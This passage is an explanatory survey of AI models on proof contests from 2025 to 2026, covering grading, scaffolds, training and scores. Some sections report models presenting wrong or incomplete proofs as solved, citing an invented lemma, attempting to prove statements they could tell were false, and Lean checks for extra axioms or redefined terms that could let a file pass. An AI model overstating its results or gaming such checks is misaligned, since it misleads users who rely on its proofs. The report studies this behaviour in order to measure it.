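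The most direct test of self-preference is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models graded five models' proofs of 272 university mathematics problems. The study compared their scores with those of 48 experts. Sharing a developer with the model that wrote the proof changed a grader's score by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the proof's quality and the grader's general strictness. This effect is so small that o4-mini's apparent favouritism in 2025 looks like an exception. Two of the seven graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, which is another reason to put proofs in a standard format before grading.

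Passing flawed proofs was a much bigger problem. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues call their strongest grader, still passed 38%. At that rate, it would have passed about 63 of the 167 imperfect solutions that the seven earlier models wrote for the 2025 USAMO. The actual number would probably be lower, since most of those solutions were far from correct, but even a few wrongly passed solutions would have outnumbered the one perfect proof.

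## Later scores and what they say about the jump

In spring 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on that year's USAMO. The table lists the main results in between and since.

| Contest | Model or system | Score | Who graded or reported it | Released after the problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | o4-mini | 19.0% | MathArena's judges | Yes |
| USAMO 2025 | o3 | 21.7% | MathArena's judges | Yes |
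| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 30.0% | MathArena's judges | Yes |
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | 49.4% | Reported by Google | Yes |
| USAMO 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 61.9% | xAI | Yes |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 | 31.6% | MathArena's judges | No |
| IMO 2025 | GPT-5, best of 32 | 38.1% | MathArena's judges | Yes |
| IMO 2025 | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | 83.3% | Official IMO graders | No |
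| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with a scaffold | 86% | Official Putnam jury | No |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | Model jury, then human review | Same month |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | Model jury, then human review | Yes |
| IMO 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 71.4% | Official IMO graders | No |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 100% | Reported by Xiaohongshu, which sent its solutions to the IMO | No |

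### More scores on the 2025 problems

The first three results come from Petrov and colleagues, who used the same grading schemes as before. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini, and its whole test cost 91 cents, compared with $6.23 for Gemini. But it earned its points on the same problems. It solved Problem 1 every time, averaged 5.3 out of 7 on Problem 4, and averaged 0.4 on the other four problems combined. Unlike the original R1, it made no critical calculation errors.

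Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini considers several hypotheses before it answers. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reports Google's score for it, which equals 83 points out of 168, so Google probably used four attempts per problem, as MathArena does. Problems 1 and 4 are worth only 56 points together, so Deep Think must have earned at least 27 points on the harder problems, where Gemini had earned one without it.

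xAI published the score for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI graded the proofs internally. A developer has an obvious interest in a high score, and by then solutions to the problems had been online for more than three months.

### New contests

The IMO of July 2025 was a better test, because most of the models were released before the problems. The *MathArena* paper reports results for six public models. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them in a knockout tournament, and human judges graded only the winning proof for each problem. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with 13.3.

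Google also entered an advanced version of Deep Think that was not yet public. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The official graders gave it 35 points, using the same criteria as for students. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems.

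In December 2025, the MathArena team submitted six sets of AI solutions to the Putnam, a proof contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The best documented set came from DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale inside a scaffold, a program that makes a model write, check and revise several attempts before answering. It scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The jury knew that an AI had written the solutions, but not which one, and used the same grading schemes as for the students.

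Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 160 of 168 points on the 2026 USAMO over four attempts at each problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 165. Step 3.5 Flash, which costs about 8 cents per problem on MathArena's tests, scored 44.6%.

GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a complete set of solutions from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Under its grading standard, a proof missing an essential step earned no points. A second model audited each proof, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

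Nvidia's system scored lower, with 30 points from the official graders, one above the gold-medal cutoff. But its developers published far more about how they achieved their score. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, released the models, training data, code and submitted proofs.

### Why the scores don't form one curve

The problems changed too much between competitions for these percentages to show a trend over time. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best of MathArena's scores on the 2025 USAMO but the worst of the six at the IMO in July, with 2.9 points out of 42, despite having 32 tries at each proof. The USAMO problems may have entered its training data, or the two easy ones may have happened to suit it, but the scores don't show which.

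Difficulty for humans is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, about covering a triangle of points with lines, was the easiest for people, yet GPT-5 averaged only 2.3 points on it. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing that side leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The experimental Google and OpenAI models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

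The computing budgets differ even more. Gemini's test on the 2025 USAMO cost $6.23 in total, while its IMO test cost about $430, mostly because Gemini wrote 32 proofs for each answer. Nvidia's system generated 2.31 billion tokens at the 2026 IMO, about 6,000 times the 384,000 reasoning tokens Gemini could use for one run through the six USAMO problems.

Finally, a MathArena judge, an official jury and a developer grading its own model may score the same proof differently. The safest comparison is between the 2025 and 2026 USAMOs, because they have the same format and the same team tested models on both without scaffolds. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. No plausible difference in problems or grading accounts for a gap that large.

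### Ability or reliability?

People disagree about what improved. Petrov and colleagues suggested that training methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) might be insufficient for tasks that need detailed logical precision. In GRPO, a model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i. The training program then calculates

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

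and makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely. Suppose one attempt out of four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The right attempt gets A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58.

This formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. The reward can come either from matching a final answer, which can teach a model to box the number 2 and stop, or from a model grader that reads the whole proof. Moshkov and colleagues rewarded proofs in their reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, and the model's proofs improved quickly. Google also added theorem-proving data to its IMO model's training. So the weakness that Petrov and colleagues saw probably came more from the rewards than from the method.

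If all the attempts at a problem fail, though, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For this reason, Moshkov and colleagues trained on problems that their model already solved in one to three of four attempts. Training of this kind mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally.

That fits the view of Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's article on the 2025 IMO. He argues that the models of early 2025 already had most of the ability they needed, and that the later gains were mainly in reliability. His evidence is the difficulty ratings that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, gave the problems. Chen rated the five IMO problems that Google and OpenAI solved from 5 to 25, and the one they failed at 50. In May, Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, which Burnham had thought in March that o3-mini was close to being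 able to solve.

The best-of-32 results support him. One MathArena judge looked at some of the unselected IMO proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. A model with a 5% chance of proving something in one attempt has about an 81% chance of proving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. The model still has to pick out the correct proof, but extra attempts only help if it is able to write one.

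Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much more out of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any further training. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. Gemini writes a solution, with instructions to put rigor first and admit to a partial result.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini nearly always used up its reasoning limit in the first step, so this gives it more room to think.
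3. Gemini, now prompted as a verifier, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. It can then review the list and remove false alarms.
5. It corrects the proof and returns to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times. With it, Gemini solved five of the six IMO problems. Gemini had scored zero on two of the six in MathArena's best-of-32 test, so it must have solved at least one of those with the scaffold. MathArena then tried the same scaffold on a university contest held after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human contestants.

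This is good evidence that a model can score low despite having a lot of ability. It is weaker evidence about the version that scored 24.4%, because Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly in May, and Huang and Yang probably used a later version.

A good reply to Burnham is that reliability is part of the ability to prove things, because a proof with one serious gap fails. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole proof will be right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. We wouldn't call a person good at proofs if they could do every step but rarely got all of them right in a row, and a user who needs a proof can't do much with a partly correct one.

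Scaffolds also seem unable to make up for some gaps in a model's ability. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, a change of scaffold raised the Chinese model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 points at the 2026 IMO. But none of the models weaker than Claude Fable 5 solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. Nvidia's system kept working after the contest deadline and made no progress on that problem either. Its developers had found earlier that doubling one model's attempts added little, while adding a differently trained version let the system solve problems that the first version could not.

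Burnham's account therefore fits the easy and medium problems of 2025 well, including the two that gave Gemini its 24%. It fits less well for the hardest problems of 2026, where some models succeeded and others failed however long they searched.

### Knowing when a proof has failed

A model can get better at writing proofs without getting better at detecting when they fail. In early 2025, the models almost always presented the problems as solved.

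A small experiment in the blog post *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* suggests that a prompt can help. Its author gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 12 problems of the 2024 IMO and 2025 USAMO, and asked it to end with a set sentence if it had no complete proof. Gemini solved three problems, ended with that sentence on three, and presented wrong or incomplete proofs of the other six. When asked to review its proofs in new sessions, it found significant gaps in four of those six and passed all three correct ones. o3-mini ended with the sentence on five problems, but on review it caught only one of its six bad proofs.

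MathArena's BrokenArXiv tests this on a larger scale. The team takes a result from the abstract of a new research paper, alters it to be false but still plausible, and asks a model to try to prove it. The model gets full marks for saying that the statement is false or that it can't prove it, and at most half marks for proving something else without saying so. A model grades the answers, but it doesn't have to check any mathematics, since any proof of a false statement is wrong.

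| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores on the USAMO but very different scores on BrokenArXiv. The comparison is imperfect because research statements are harder than olympiad problems, and a model might fail to detect that one is false. But a second test in *Beyond Benchmarks* makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the team asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether each statement was true or false, it marked 61% of the false statements as false, and only 19% of the true ones. It scored just 14% on the same false statements when the prompt asked for a proof. Gemini could often detect that a statement was false, but it tended to go along with a request to prove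 it.

Letting the models criticize and revise their proofs helped less than it had at the IMO. Gemini rose from 14% to 35%, while GLM 5.1 stayed at about 12%. The models mostly tried to repair their proofs when they should have rejected the statement they were trying to prove.

Nvidia's system was built around checking proofs, but it still missed some of its own failures at the IMO. More than half of the examples in one stage of its training were about verifying proofs, and at the IMO it accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favorable. Its internal score was about 32 points, while the official score was 30. A separate jury of models made the same mistake. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each.

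### Proofs that a computer can check

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Luong and Lockhart report that AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

With Lean, nobody has to decide whether a step is trivial or whether a gap matters, and clear writing gets no credit. Lean would have rejected Gemini's invented "Fair Partition Lemma" at once, because it requires a proof of the lemma, not a reference to a paper.

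People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. When MathArena tests models on research problems in Lean, it restores the original statement before checking the proof, in case the model has proved something weaker. It also rejects extra axioms and looks for redefined terms, either of which could let a file pass without proving the intended result. In spring 2026, the best score on these problems was 17%, with a limit of 200 tool calls per attempt.

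Lean proofs are also hard to read, as Huang and Yang point out, so a contest entry usually needs a version in ordinary language too. The Lean-based system in *Magenta* (2026) produced both for the 2026 IMO. Its developers added a final judge to check that the Lean proof matched the problem and covered every argument in the written solution, because Lean can't check either of these by itself.
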